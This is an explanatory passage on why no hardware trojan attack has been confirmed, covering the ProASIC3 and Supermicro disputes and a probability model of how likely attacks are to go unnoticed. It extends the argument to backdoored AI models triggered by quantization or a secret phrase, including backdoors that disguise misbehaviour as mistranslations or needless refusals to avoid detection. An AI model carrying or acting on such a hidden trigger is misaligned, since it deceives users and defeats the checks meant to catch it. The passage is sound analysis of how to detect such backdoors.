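Researchers have to invent their test cases because they have no real ones. Krieg wrote in 2023 that nobody had reported a real hardware trojan attack, so everything in the field rested on assumptions about what attackers would do. Two well-known claims of such attacks remain in dispute.

In 2012, researchers Sergei Skorobogatov and Christopher Woods announced that they had found a backdoor in the ProASIC3, an FPGA with military uses. They said a secret key they had extracted gave access to protected functions of the chip. The manufacturer, Microsemi, replied that it had not designed any feature to bypass users' security, and that the key was for an internal test facility that it disabled in shipped chips. The dispute is partly about intent, because a hidden test function can be a serious weakness but is a hardware trojan only if someone inserted it maliciously.

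In October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny spy chips to server circuit boards made for the US company Supermicro, and that Apple and Amazon had found them. All three companies denied it, and the US Department of Homeland Security said it had no reason to doubt them. Supermicro later announced that an outside investigation had found no malicious hardware. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, but nobody has publicly produced such a board. Even if the story were true, the attackers would have added a component to a board rather than altered a chip's design.

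There appears to be no confirmed public case of a transformation-triggered backdoor outside research.

### What the lack of confirmed cases can show

The lack of cases is informative only if people would probably have found and reported them. Suppose *N* real attacks have taken place and each has an independent probability *d* of becoming publicly known. The chance that the public has heard of none is

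(1 − *d*)^*N*.

If *d* is 50%, the chance that five attacks would all stay unknown is only about 3%, so the absence of known attacks would be good evidence that there have been very few. If *d* is 1%, the chance that even 50 attacks would all stay unknown is about 60%, and it would fall below 5% only with about 300 attacks.

For chips, *d* is probably low. A thorough inspection needs an advanced laboratory and destroys the chip, so very few chips get one. A government or company that found a trojan might also keep quiet about it. The lack of confirmed cases is therefore weak evidence that trojans are rare. It does count against the idea that attackers often use trojans with obvious effects, since people would be more likely to notice those.

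For models, *d* depends on the backdoor. If a popular model advertised a restaurant whenever people quantized it, thousands of users would see the result, and somebody would probably compare it with the source model. The lack of such reports is fairly good evidence that blatant backdoors like this are uncommon in popular models, but much weaker evidence about models with few users.

Subtler misbehaviour could escape notice even in a popular model. In the threat model that Dardini and colleagues use, an attack succeeds only if the misbehaviour looks like a natural limitation of the model rather than an obvious error. Users may blame compression for a mistranslation or an unnecessary refusal and never report it. If a backdoor also needs a secret phrase, most users will never see the misbehaviour, so a lack of reports is almost no evidence that the model is free of backdoors.

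The figure of 10 compromised models in 10,000 is therefore a guess, and the true number could be zero. If researchers quantized and tested 3,000 randomly chosen public models and found no backdoors, they could be 95% confident that fewer than about 1 in 1,000 public models contain a backdoor of the kind their test reliably catches.
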